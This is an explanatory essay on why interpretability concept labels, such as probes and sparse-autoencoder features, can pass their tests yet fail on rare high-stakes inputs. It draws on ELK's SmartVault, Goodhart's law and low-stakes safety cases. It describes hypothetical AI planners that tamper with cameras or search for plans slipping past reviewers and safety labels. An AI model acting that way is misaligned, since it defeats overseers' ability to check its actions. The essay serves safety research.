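# Why the rare inputs on which concept labels fail matter most for AI safety

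## What does it mean for a concept label to be right on tests and wrong elsewhere?

Modern AI systems learn from data. Their builders choose how a system learns, but they do not write the rules it follows and mostly cannot read them. Interpretability research tries to work out those rules by looking inside the system. One common method is to find a pattern of activity inside a trained model and give it a plain-language name, such as "deception", "harmful request" or "the diamond is safe". If the name is right, a company could use the pattern to control what the system does. It could block an answer whenever the "deception" pattern is active, or approve a plan only when the "diamond is safe" pattern is active.

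Researchers check concept labels on inputs they can judge for themselves. A label can pass all these checks and still be wrong on other inputs. Some people in AI safety argue that these other inputs carry most of the risk of catastrophe, even if they are rare. Their argument depends on what a label is and what testing it can measure.

### How a pattern gets its label

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers called activations, layer after layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. "A dog" and "the colour red" qualify. So do units for which no human language has a word, though the survey notes that researchers have hardly explored these. In this section, an internal concept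 is a pattern in a model's activations that the model uses to represent something about its input. A concept label is the word or phrase that researchers attach to that pattern as a hypothesis about what it represents.

Researchers can start with a word and look for the matching pattern in a model's activations. They usually do this by training a probe, a simple classifier that detects a labelled concept from the activations. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) built probes for 148 kinds of object in an image-recognition network. For "horse", they would take 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without, record the activations for each picture in one late layer, and fit a flat boundary between the two groups. The boundary has a direction v and an offset b. For a new picture with activations z, the probe computes z·v + b and answers "horse" if the result is above zero.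 Probes for language models work similarly. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept and takes the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction.

The other route is to start from the pattern and find a word for it. Researchers train a network called a sparse autoencoder to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It approximates the activations h as Dz, where D is a large dictionary of directions and z is a list of strengths that are nearly all zero. The features have no names, so researchers collect texts that activate a given feature, ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common, and check whether a second language model can use the description to predict the feature's activity on new text.

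A label's test result depends a good deal on which texts are used. In an early version of the procedure, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote each description from five of the fragments that activated the feature most strongly. The description was then tested on five more strong fragments and five random ones. According to the paper, random fragments alone would be a better test if there were enough of them, but a random sample of 640 tokens (words or pieces of words) would probably contain strong examples of only the most common features. Newer tests cover a wider range of examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws examples from every level of activation, tests each description on up to 50 active and 50 inactive examples from separate articles, and adds a harder set in which a similar feature is active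 but the one under test is not. It reports the result as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

### What a test of the label measures

For an input x, let M(x) be yes if the internal concept's pattern is active and no if it is not. Let H(x) be yes if x is a case of what the human label means and no if it is not. A divergent input is one on which M(x) and H(x) differ.

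The test distribution, P, is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, on which researchers checked the label. The deployment distribution, Q, is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, that the model meets in use. A test of the label estimates one quantity:

Pr(M(x) ≠ H(x)), with x drawn from P.

If some inputs never occur under the test distribution P, the test result is the same whatever M does on them. Two internal concepts that agree on every input P can produce therefore get identical scores, even if they disagree on all other inputs.

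H(x) depends on the facts, but testers have to score the label with their own judgement of the facts, J(x), so the test compares M with J rather than H. This is harmless as long as J(x) = H(x). Testers ensure that by picking only inputs they can judge, so the test leaves out the rest.

A pattern can be active when the concept in its label is absent, or inactive when the concept is present. Which error is dangerous depends on the label. For "the diamond is safe", the dangerous error is that the pattern is active when the diamond is gone. For "deception", it is that the pattern is inactive while the model deceives.

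Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show that a good test score is weak evidence that a probe detects its concept. After training an ordinary horse probe, they collected pictures it had wrongly flagged as containing horses and used them as the positive examples for a second probe. The second probe had no horses in its training pictures, so it could only learn to detect whatever tends to accompany them. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way still classified 74% of test pictures correctly, against 81% for the ordinary ones (guessing gives 50%). The two sorts of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction). For comparison, the similarity between probes for "sink" and "toilet", two different things found in the same room, was 0.44. These were small probes on one image network, and 81% is not a strong score, so the size of the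 effect may not carry over to a careful probe on a large language model. The reasoning still applies there, because if a concept and the things that usually accompany it nearly always appear together in the test, the score cannot distinguish a probe that detects the concept from one that detects those other things.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron recounted historical events and opened with a date. In novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. A label based on any one of these collections would have looked right to someone who had only that collection. Across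 four collections, the neurons they annotated showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to each collection covering only a narrow part of possible English. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes it partly to looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most.

Sparse autoencoders were meant to yield cleaner units than single neurons, and to a fair extent they do. The remaining errors are often failures to respond to text that fits the concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, and counted how often the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability measure, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poorly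 matched texts seem not to explain these failures. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, found 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. But the study could only test features that activated in at least 15 texts within two million tokens and still responded when the texts were shortened. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled and excluded the rarest.

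A change in the inputs can also make labels less accurate overall. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a language model judged whether the labels of active features matched the picture the network was given. The labels matched unfamiliar pictures less often than familiar ones, and the gap was wider in later layers.

### The SmartVault

In all of these cases, someone could look at the input and say what the right answer was. The problem is harder when nobody can. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report from the research organisation Alignment Research Center (ARC), builds a thought experiment around such an input.

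The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to humans. The footage can look good because the diamond is safe, but also because the actions swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

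However, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted the footage correctly. So the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. A probe does a similar job in a real model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) uses probes to turn patterns in activations into information that people can read. In the notation above, M(x) is the reporter's answer, and H(x) is whether the diamond is actually there.

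The developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. Christiano and colleagues imagine a weak AI running the vault during training, so people can follow everything that happens. The AI sometimes tampers with the sensors, but clumsily enough for anyone to notice. They then describe two reporters this training could produce.

The direct translator looks up the answer in the predictor's model of the world and puts it into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.

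The human simulator uses only two parts of the predictor's picture of the world, the actions and the footage. It predicts what a person would conclude from them and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Diamond there? | What a human viewer concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a robber in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber walks out with the diamond on camera | No | No | No | No |
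| A robber tapes a crude photograph over the lens | No | No | No | No |
| A sophisticated plan leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Training data can contain only situations like those in the first three rows. Training lowers the loss, which is the sum of the reporter's errors against the human answers J(x). The direct translator outputs H(x) and the human simulator outputs J(x). On every training example J(x) = H(x), so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, however much of this data we use. They differ only where J(x) and H(x) differ, which is where humans can no longer tell what happened. The problem is worse if the human labellers make mistakes, because the human simulator copies the mistakes and gets a lower loss, so training selects for it.

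An obvious remedy is harder training data. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault to fool another, and then supply the true answers. That would defeat a reporter that imitates the fooled observer, but not one that imitates the best reasoning humans are capable of, checking every software flaw a person could think of. Such a reporter would fail only on attacks that rely on something no human understands, such as an unknown physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory. Harder data therefore widens the range of inputs on which the imitating reporter is right, but within that range its answers still match those of an honest reporter, so training can't tell them apart.

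The example supports only a fairly limited conclusion. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case, and they do not claim that training would find the human simulator. They think it plausible at first sight that translation is the more natural solution, because the predictor has already modeled the scene. They consider only what they call narrow questions, where the wrong answer is unambiguously wrong, so the problem does not depend on borderline meanings of "in the room". ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

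Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give another example, of a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct from an engineer's verdicts, all of them accurate. It may learn to predict correctness or to predict the engineer's verdict, and these differ when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper calls a system that reproduces the judgement of its grader, human or not, an "evaluation simulator", and proves that feedback on behaviour alone cannot rule one out with certainty.

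### What "rare" means

Calling divergent inputs rare can mean several things, and the argument changes with the meaning.

The inputs on which a label fails may be rare in the test, with little or no weight in P. That depends on what the testers chose to include, so the same inputs may be common elsewhere. For example, sentences about historical dates are rare among Quora questions, but a language model processes them every day.

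The inputs on which a concept label fails may be rare in deployment, with little weight in the deployment distribution Q. For example, a burglar who can forge a vault's camera feed might come once in ten years. This kind of rarity is reassuring unless the harm in each case is large enough to make up for the low frequency.

The inputs on which the label fails may also be rare today and common later, because Q itself changes. While a weak system runs the vault, undetectable tampering almost never happens. If a much stronger planner replaces it and searches a vast number of plans for ones that produce good-looking footage, it could routinely find plans that involve such tampering. An earlier measurement of Q would then be out of date, even though it was accurate for its period.

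### The argument and the reply

A high-stakes decision is a single decision, or one of a small number, that can cause large and irreversible harm. With that term, the argument runs as follows:

1. For at least some labels that matter to safety, divergent inputs exist.
2. High-stakes decisions that could end in catastrophe fall disproportionately among the divergent inputs.
3. Tests of the label do not reach those inputs.
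4. Someone acts on the label when such a decision comes up, with no other check that would catch the error.

If all four premises hold, a label can pass its tests and leave most of the catastrophic risk in place. The experiments above support the first premise well for present-day labels. The second is the most open to dispute, because an input can be unfamiliar or dangerous without being both. The third is true almost by construction in the SmartVault, but not everywhere, since a second collection of text was enough to expose the wrong label on neuron 221. The fourth is about people and institutions, because a wrong label does damage only if someone relies on it.

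The reply to the argument is that most of the important things AI systems do, including most of the harmful ones, happen on ordinary inputs that tests can reach. On this view, labels that are reliable on those inputs remove most of the risk, and studying the unusual inputs where labels fail takes effort away from failures that people can already find and fix.

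## How can a few wrong labels outweigh all the right ones?

The total harm from wrong labels depends on how often they occur and how much harm each one does, which can vary enormously between inputs. If a "deception" label misses a white lie about a restaurant, it does little harm, but missing a false report that a reactor's cooling system works could lead to disaster.

### Expected harm

Let Q(x) be the frequency of an input x in the deployment distribution, and L(x) the loss if the label is wrong on x and someone acts on it. The expected harm per input is

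Σ Q(x) · L(x), summed over all divergent inputs x.

Multiplying this by the number of inputs per day gives the expected harm per day. Inputs on which the label is right add nothing.

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the label is right, depends only on the frequencies and leaves out the loss L(x). AUROC leaves out the loss too. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), using accuracy amounts to assuming that all errors are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating wrongful imprisonment as no worse than wrongful release.

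Engineers in some fields already weight errors by severity. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes a measure called expected cost, which is standard in speaker verification, where software decides whether speakers are who they claim to be. The evaluator sets one penalty for accepting an impostor and another for rejecting the real person, then averages the penalties over the evaluation data. This is better than accuracy, but it falls short for concept labels because it gives every error of the same type the same penalty, whereas the harm from missing a deception depends on what the deception is about. Like any test result, it also leaves out errors on inputs that are missing from the evaluation data.

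The table uses invented numbers to show how much the loss term can matter. Suppose a model handles a billion queries a day, which is a realistic scale. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

| | Ordinary errors | Rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| How often the label is wrong | 1 query in 100 | 1 query in 1,000,000 |
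| Wrong labels per day | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that govern a high-stakes decision | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss | 1 unit per error | 100 million units per high-stakes decision, otherwise nothing |
| Expected harm per day | 10 million units | 100 million units |

Both columns contain divergent inputs. The rare errors make up about 0.01% of all errors but cause 91% of the expected harm. Halving the ordinary errors raises accuracy from 99% to 99.5% but reduces the expected harm by less than 5%. Eliminating the rare errors reduces it by 91%, although accuracy rises by only 0.0001 of a percentage point.

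The conclusion reverses if the loss from each wrong high-stakes decision is small enough. The example has one such decision per day on average, so the two columns are equal when it causes a loss of 10 million units. If it causes a loss of 1 million, the ordinary errors do ten times as much harm as the rare ones.

A disaster every day is unrealistic, and people would notice within a week. If the wrong high-stakes decision happens once in ten years instead, the break-even loss rises to 36.5 billion units, because the ordinary errors cause 10 million units of loss on each of the 3,650 days in that period. A rarer failure has to cause a larger loss to outweigh the ordinary errors, so someone who thinks rare inputs dominate needs a reason to believe that losses of that size are possible.

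### The fire insurer

Companies usually improve a product by fixing problems as they come up. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that this does little good when most of the expected loss comes from rare events.

Wentworth imagines a fire insurance company with revenue of $2.5 million a month. In most months, claims are low. About once a year they reach $5 million, and about once in ten years $25 million. In general, the company sees claims of around N million dollars every N^1.5 months. He gives its expected profit in a random month as minus infinity. Every claim is finite, but large claims become rarer too slowly to offset their growing size. Such claims are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are common enough to dominate the average.

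After each big fire, the company then finds a way to prevent others of that sort. But fires of different sizes tend to have different causes, so preventing the once-a-year fires does little about the once-a-decade ones. After a few decades the company has eliminated 95% of fires, including nearly all of the $5 million and $25 million ones. Its expected profit is still minus infinity, because that was due to the largest fires. Wentworth adds that the company may be worse off, since it has lost the mid-sized fires that served as warnings. One commenter replied that if the causes are unrelated, the smaller fires were never warnings of the larger ones.

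Whether the average claim is infinite depends on how we read the N^1.5 rule. Suppose the chance of a claim larger than x falls in proportion to x^−α, where α is the tail index. The average is finite only if α is more than 1. The calculation in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* uses the probability density, the relative chance of a claim of almost exactly x. If 1.5 is the exponent of the density, α is 0.5 and the average is infinite. But it seems more natural to read the rule as claims of N million *or more* every N^1.5 months, which makes α 1.5 and the average finite.

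The table below works out both readings, assuming that the rule holds from $1 million upwards.

| Expected claims per month | α = 1.5 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the size of a claim | $3 million | Infinite |
| No claims above $10 billion | $3 million | $100 million |
| No claims above $10 billion, after preventing all fires up to $25 million | $0.6 million | $96 million |

With α at 1.5, fixing problems as they come up removes about four-fifths of the expected claims and makes a company that was losing money profitable. With α at 0.5, the same effort removes only 4% of them. Wentworth's argument is therefore right for some heavy-tailed losses and wrong for others, and we can find out which kind we have only from data.

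Real insurance data contain both kinds. *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) puts the tail index of 2,167 Danish fire claims from the 1980s at about 1.5, so their average is finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects cases with heavier tails. Some Belgian fire losses have an index of about 1. For banks' operational losses, the estimates are below 1 in six of eight business lines, but only two are significantly below 1. Cyber losses have an index between 0.6 and 0.7. They are probably the most similar of these to failures of AI systems, but nobody has a comparable record of losses from wrong concept labels.

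Several commenters objected that real losses are bounded. One supposed that the worst possible event, in which every insured building burns down, costs $10 billion. Under Wentworth's rule it would happen about once in 83,000 years, and the commenter concluded that the company would be profitable. But on either reading, the capped claims in the table still exceed the revenue of $2.5 million until the company starts preventing fires. The cap does make the expected claims finite. Another commenter pointed out that claims can fit a power law in every observed case and still stop at a hard limit, so we can't infer how large losses behave from small ones.

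Wentworth accepts that most losses are bounded, but argues that long tails usually come from many unrelated corner cases, each with limited consequences, whose frequencies add up. He takes a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, in which failures arise when six of them interact, and counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where a problem could occur. If the order of the six doesn't matter, the number is about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix one at a time. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are a million corner cases and each comes up once in 100 million trips. Together they would cause a failure on one trip in 100. Fixing 10,000 of them would prevent only 1% of those failures.

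A commenter objected that a large number of possible failures doesn't make failure likely. The cars he had in mind failed in simpler ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Wentworth replied that engineers whose cars still failed in these ways had not yet started on the long tail. The objection seems right on this narrow point, because we can't infer Q(x) from the number of terms in the sum. The corner cases matter only if their combined frequency is high, which people can measure once the cars are on the road.

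Wentworth makes an exception for existential risk, where he thinks the size of a single event matters most. So rare inputs can dominate the expected harm through many moderate losses or through a few enormous ones. Many moderate losses would at least show up in the total, even if each looked like a freak accident, but there might be no sign of the enormous ones until the first happens. In that case, a limit on the size of the loss is reassuring only if it is low, which in the example of the billion queries means below 10 million times the harm from an ordinary error.

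### When the average is enough

Paul Christiano, one of the authors of the SmartVault thought experiment, has described conditions under which none of this is a concern. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only a system's average behaviour counts. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate his definition using three quantities:

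- ρ, the largest loss that any single decision can cause;
- k, the delay before retraining, which we can count in decisions;
- T, the total number of decisions.

The product ρk is roughly the most damage a system can do before its developers retrain it. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

In such a setting, developers don't need to find the divergent inputs in advance. When the model meets a new kind of input, it may behave badly for a while. The developers collect the bad decisions and retrain the model on them, and it improves. Regret is the total shortfall over this process compared with having an aligned system make all the decisions. If the training signal is perfect, regret is at most a constant times ρk√T.

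Suppose the constant is 1, ρ is 1 unit, k is 100 decisions and T is 100 million decisions. The square root of T is 10,000, so the bound is 1 × 100 × 10,000, or 1 million units, which is 0.01 units per decision. With 100 times as many decisions, the bound on total regret rises only tenfold and the bound per decision falls to 0.001, so early mistakes matter less and less as good decisions accumulate.

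The bound is multiplied by the delay k because it allows for inputs that change in unhelpful ways. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that delay multiplies regret when an adversary chooses the problems, but only adds to it when they come from a fixed random process. The proof of the √T part assumes convex losses, for which improving step by step leads to the best solution. Neural networks don't have convex losses. Christiano expects them to behave similarly, but that is his judgement and not a proven result.

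The perfect training signal is a more serious assumption. If the graders themselves approve wrong answers in a fraction ε′ of cases, retraining does not correct those errors. Buhl and colleagues add a term ρε′T to the bound to cover them, and this term grows in proportion to T. If the graders are wrong once in 1,000 decisions, it comes to 100,000 units in the example above, a tenth of the original bound. At 10 billion decisions the two terms are equal, and beyond that the uncorrected errors dominate. The perfect fake in the SmartVault would lead to an error of this kind. Even when every decision is small, then, good average behaviour requires graders who can eventually recognise what went wrong. (Many small errors that nobody recognises can also add up to a catastrophe.)

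Now suppose that one decision can destroy everything of value, and that everything is worth 100 million units, or one unit for each of the 100 million decisions. Then ρ is 100 million and, with the same k and T, the bound is 100 trillion units, a million times more than there is to lose. A system that destroyed everything with its first decision would satisfy this bound, and retraining it afterwards would not help. To bring the bound down to 0.01 units per decision, the system would have to make 10^24 decisions, which would take 2.7 trillion years at a billion decisions a day.

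The problem is wider than this one bound. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that online learning theory usually aims for average regret to approach zero, which implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. They propose instead to multiply together each decision's probability of avoiding catastrophe, which gives the system's chance of getting through all the decisions safely. In the example of the billion queries, the chance that a given query leads to a wrong high-stakes decision is one in a billion, which looks excellent as an average. But the chance of getting through a day without such a decision is about 37%, and through a week less than 0.1%.

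*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without trying them. Some theories of learning measure an agent's performance only against the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell is doing perfectly well, because all its available actions are equally bad. The paper also gives the more everyday example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

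Asking a human for help doesn't always solve this. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a system that asks a mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. They also give an algorithm that brings the total risk towards zero while asking less and less often, but it works only if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe on one input is nearly as safe on similar ones.

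At Knight Capital, one failure outweighed a long run of good decisions. In Wentworth's account, the firm was the largest high-frequency trader in US shares when, on 1 August 2012, someone accidentally connected the real market to a component that generated random test orders. Fixing the mistake took about 45 minutes, and by then the company was finished. The mistake was in how people deployed the software, which the firm's tests didn't cover. It had nothing to do with concept labels, but nobody could have predicted it from the firm's average performance up to 31 July.

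Developers can try to make a deployment low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues do this in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an offline datacentre. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a report, then the developers reset the datacentre. The occasional error is tolerable if sabotaging the research would take many bad actions and the agent's error rate is too low for it to take that many between resets. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. But they say the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

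### What the arithmetic leaves open

These calculations show that rare inputs can carry most of the risk if the numbers are right, not that they do. The result in the billion-query example depends partly on the table's assumption that none of the 10 million ordinary errors per day affects a high-stakes decision. If one did, and caused the same 100 million units of harm, the ordinary errors would cause 110 million units of harm a day and outweigh the rare ones.

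Ordinary errors are so much more numerous than rare errors that they would do far more harm if both were equally likely to affect a high-stakes decision. With the invented numbers, the rare errors do more harm only if high-stakes decisions are at least 11,000 times as common among them as among ordinary errors. The premise that high-stakes decisions fall disproportionately among divergent inputs must therefore hold by at least that factor, and supporting it requires an argument about how labels fail.

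L(x) could instead tend to be small where labels are wrong. Buhl and colleagues find it plausible that human graders make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about mild ones, so that the errors that remain after training are inconsequential. They offer this as a hope, without data. If they are right, accuracy overstates the danger from wrong labels.

Some of the disagreement is about whether a catastrophe would come from a mistake or from a system trying to cause one. In the comments on *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, one participant expected AI systems to make plenty of dumb mistakes, some of them fatal, but thought it very hard to cause an existential catastrophe without competently trying to. A system that competent would have to generalise well to new situations, so he saw little reason to expect a long tail of failures in its understanding of what people want. Wentworth replied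 that predicting the world well doesn't guarantee that a system's objectives match human ones, although he gave alignment by default at least a 20% chance.

A claim about how often a failure happens needs as much evidence as a claim about how much harm it does. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often treat the existence of a bad case as decisive when they should ask how common it is. Training, for example, does not search for dangerous models, so the danger depends on what share of the models it might produce are dangerous. He makes an exception when something is searching for the bad case. An unaligned AI whose plans have to get past ten smart human reviewers will probably find a plan with a flaw they miss, however rare such plans are.

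## Why would labels fail where the stakes are highest?

In the example of the billion queries, rare errors did more harm than ordinary ones only if high-stakes decisions were at least 11,000 times as common among the rare errors. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose two of the day's billion queries involve high-stakes decisions and the label is wrong on one of the two, as in the example. If ordinary errors affect such decisions at their usual rate of 1 in 100, they cause one wrong decision every 50 days. High-stakes decisions are then 500,000 times as common among the rare errors as among the ordinary ones.

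The premise is therefore that a label is wrong much more often on high-stakes decisions than on other inputs. An error rate of 50% on high-stakes decisions and 1% elsewhere would be more than enough to support it. If the two rates are about equal, an ordinary test already measures how often the label is wrong on high-stakes decisions.

There are four main reasons, not equally strong, to expect labels to fail where the stakes are highest. Researchers have no examples of catastrophes to learn from. Measures that agree on typical cases can disagree on extreme ones. A planner may search for inputs on which the label fails. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

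### No examples to learn from

Catastrophes are rare, and researchers can't stage a real one to test a label. They can check a "deception" label by having a model lie about a restaurant, but not by having it lie to the operators of a working reactor.

The shortage affects the features as well as the tests of their labels. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a large sample of text. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the sample probably contains none, so the autoencoder may not learn the features that would help predict a catastrophe.

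To get around this, ARC considers calculating the autoencoder's loss mathematically over a range of inputs broad enough to include catastrophic ones, so that nobody has to find such an input. But the loss is still an average, so training may favour features that matter for typical behaviour. ARC's example is a "lethality" feature, which might help estimate the chance of a catastrophe but be almost useless for modelling typical inputs.

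Suppose a semicolon feature is active on one text in 100 and a lethality feature on one in a billion, and each improves the reconstruction by the same amount when it is active. The semicolon feature then reduces the average error 10 million times as much as the lethality feature. An autoencoder has room for a limited number of features, so training would drop the lethality feature long before the semicolon one.

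ARC argues this but reports no experiment on it. One objection is that a model may not need a separate pattern for catastrophe. It could represent a plan to poison a reservoir through common concepts such as poison, drinking water and large quantities, for which researchers have plenty of data. ARC itself imagines a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if the action is extreme in 20 directions at once. If each extreme value occurs independently on one input in 100, all 20 occur together with a probability of 10^−40, but each is common enough to study.

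Missing data makes the error rate on high-stakes decisions unknown, but not necessarily high. A lie about a cooling system has a lot in common with a lie about a restaurant, so a label that works for one may work for the other. If the label carries no information about catastrophic cases, its yes-or-no answers might be wrong about half the time. That would be bad enough to satisfy the premise, but without data we can't tell which is true.

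### Agreement on typical cases, separation at the extremes

Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) starts with an example about physical strength. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip.

Alexander thinks concepts such as happiness behave similarly. A child learns the word from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. One child may base the concept on how people rate their lives, and another on how much positive emotion they feel. Both will say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They might agree on 99.9% of such questions and never discover the difference unless someone asks them to compare Costa Rica with Finland, where people rate their lives highly but feel less positive emotion. A concept label could differ from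 the internal concept behind it in the same way.

How far a label's score departs from the true quantity depends on how the two are distributed. Suppose both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Among inputs with a score of x, the true value averages ρx, so the score is too high by (1 − ρ)x on average. With a correlation of 0.95, that average gap is 0.05 at a score of 1 and 0.3 at a score of 6. Only about one input in a billion scores 6 or more, but the true value at a score of 6 still averages 5.7, so someone who picked such an input would get very nearly what they wanted.

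The label does get worse at ranking inputs. Among those that score above six, the correlation between score and true value is only about 0.43, so the score is a poor guide to which of these excellent inputs is best. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that if the true quantity varies more than the error, this correlation approaches zero as the selection gets stricter, while the true quantity keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

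Alexander noticed that his comparison between strength and morality is imperfect. People with very strong grips still have fairly strong arms, but moral theories that agree about charity and theft recommend very different futures when taken to extremes. Strength behaves like the normal distribution, while the moral theories diverge much further, which requires a different kind of error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) identify one in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They model the score as the true value plus an error, and consider accepting only inputs that score above a high cut-off. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted inputs approaches the average of all inputs as the cut-off rises, so the gain from selection shrinks to zero. This happens because a very high score requires a very high true value or a very large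 error, and very large errors are far more common. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail, the average true value of the accepted inputs rises without limit, provided the true value itself has no upper limit.

Harmful errors can be very hard to see in ordinary data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true value again follows the normal distribution, and the label's error is zero except on one input in 10,000, where it adds 10 to the score. The correlation between score and true value is then 0.995, higher than the first label's 0.95. The table gives the average true value of the inputs each label lets through.

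| Accept only scores above | Normal error, correlation 0.95 | Rare large errors, correlation 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 0.0 |

Up to a cut-off of three, the two labels are equally useful. At six, nearly every input that passes the second label does so because of the error, and it is no better than an input picked at random. A test on 1,000 random inputs would have a 90% chance of containing none of these errors. (Since the error in this example is never more than 10, a cut-off far above 10 would work again. With a truly heavy tail it would not.)

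Kwa and colleagues provide some evidence on whether real labels have such errors. They studied two reward models, networks trained to score a language model's answers as a human judge would. The scores for tens of thousands of texts looked mostly light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. When they searched for texts that one of the models would score very highly, the highest score they found was only 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. These results are reassuring, but only about two fairly small models. The researchers also measured whole scores rather than errors, and they acknowledge that a more powerful search might find something worse.

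They also doubt that errors are independent of the true value in practice, and without independence a light tail isn't enough. In one of their examples, the error follows a normal distribution when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every true value, yet strict selection still drives the average true value of the selected inputs to zero, because only inputs with true values between −1 and 1 can have large positive errors.

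Selecting on a score can even do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it makes things worse. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is low, so selecting for a high score drives the true value towards its minimum.

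If errors are normally distributed, the divergence between scores and true values at the extremes is therefore a weak reason to think labels fail where the stakes are highest. It is a strong reason if errors are heavy-tailed or tend to be large where the true value is low. Extreme scores are also different from high stakes, since a decision that could destroy a city may get an unremarkable score. Extreme scores become dangerous mainly when something selects for them.

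### A planner that looks for approval

Suppose an AI system generates many plans and carries out the one that scores highest on a "this plan is safe" label. One plan in a million wrongly gets a favourable score, and that score is higher than any correctly scored plan can get. If the system considers only one plan, it has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a bad one. With 1,000 plans the chance is 0.1%, with a million it is 63%, and with 10 million it is over 99.99%. The label is equally accurate in every case, but searching through enough plans makes its rare error almost certain to occur. The SmartVault's planner creates the same problem because it searches for good-looking footage.

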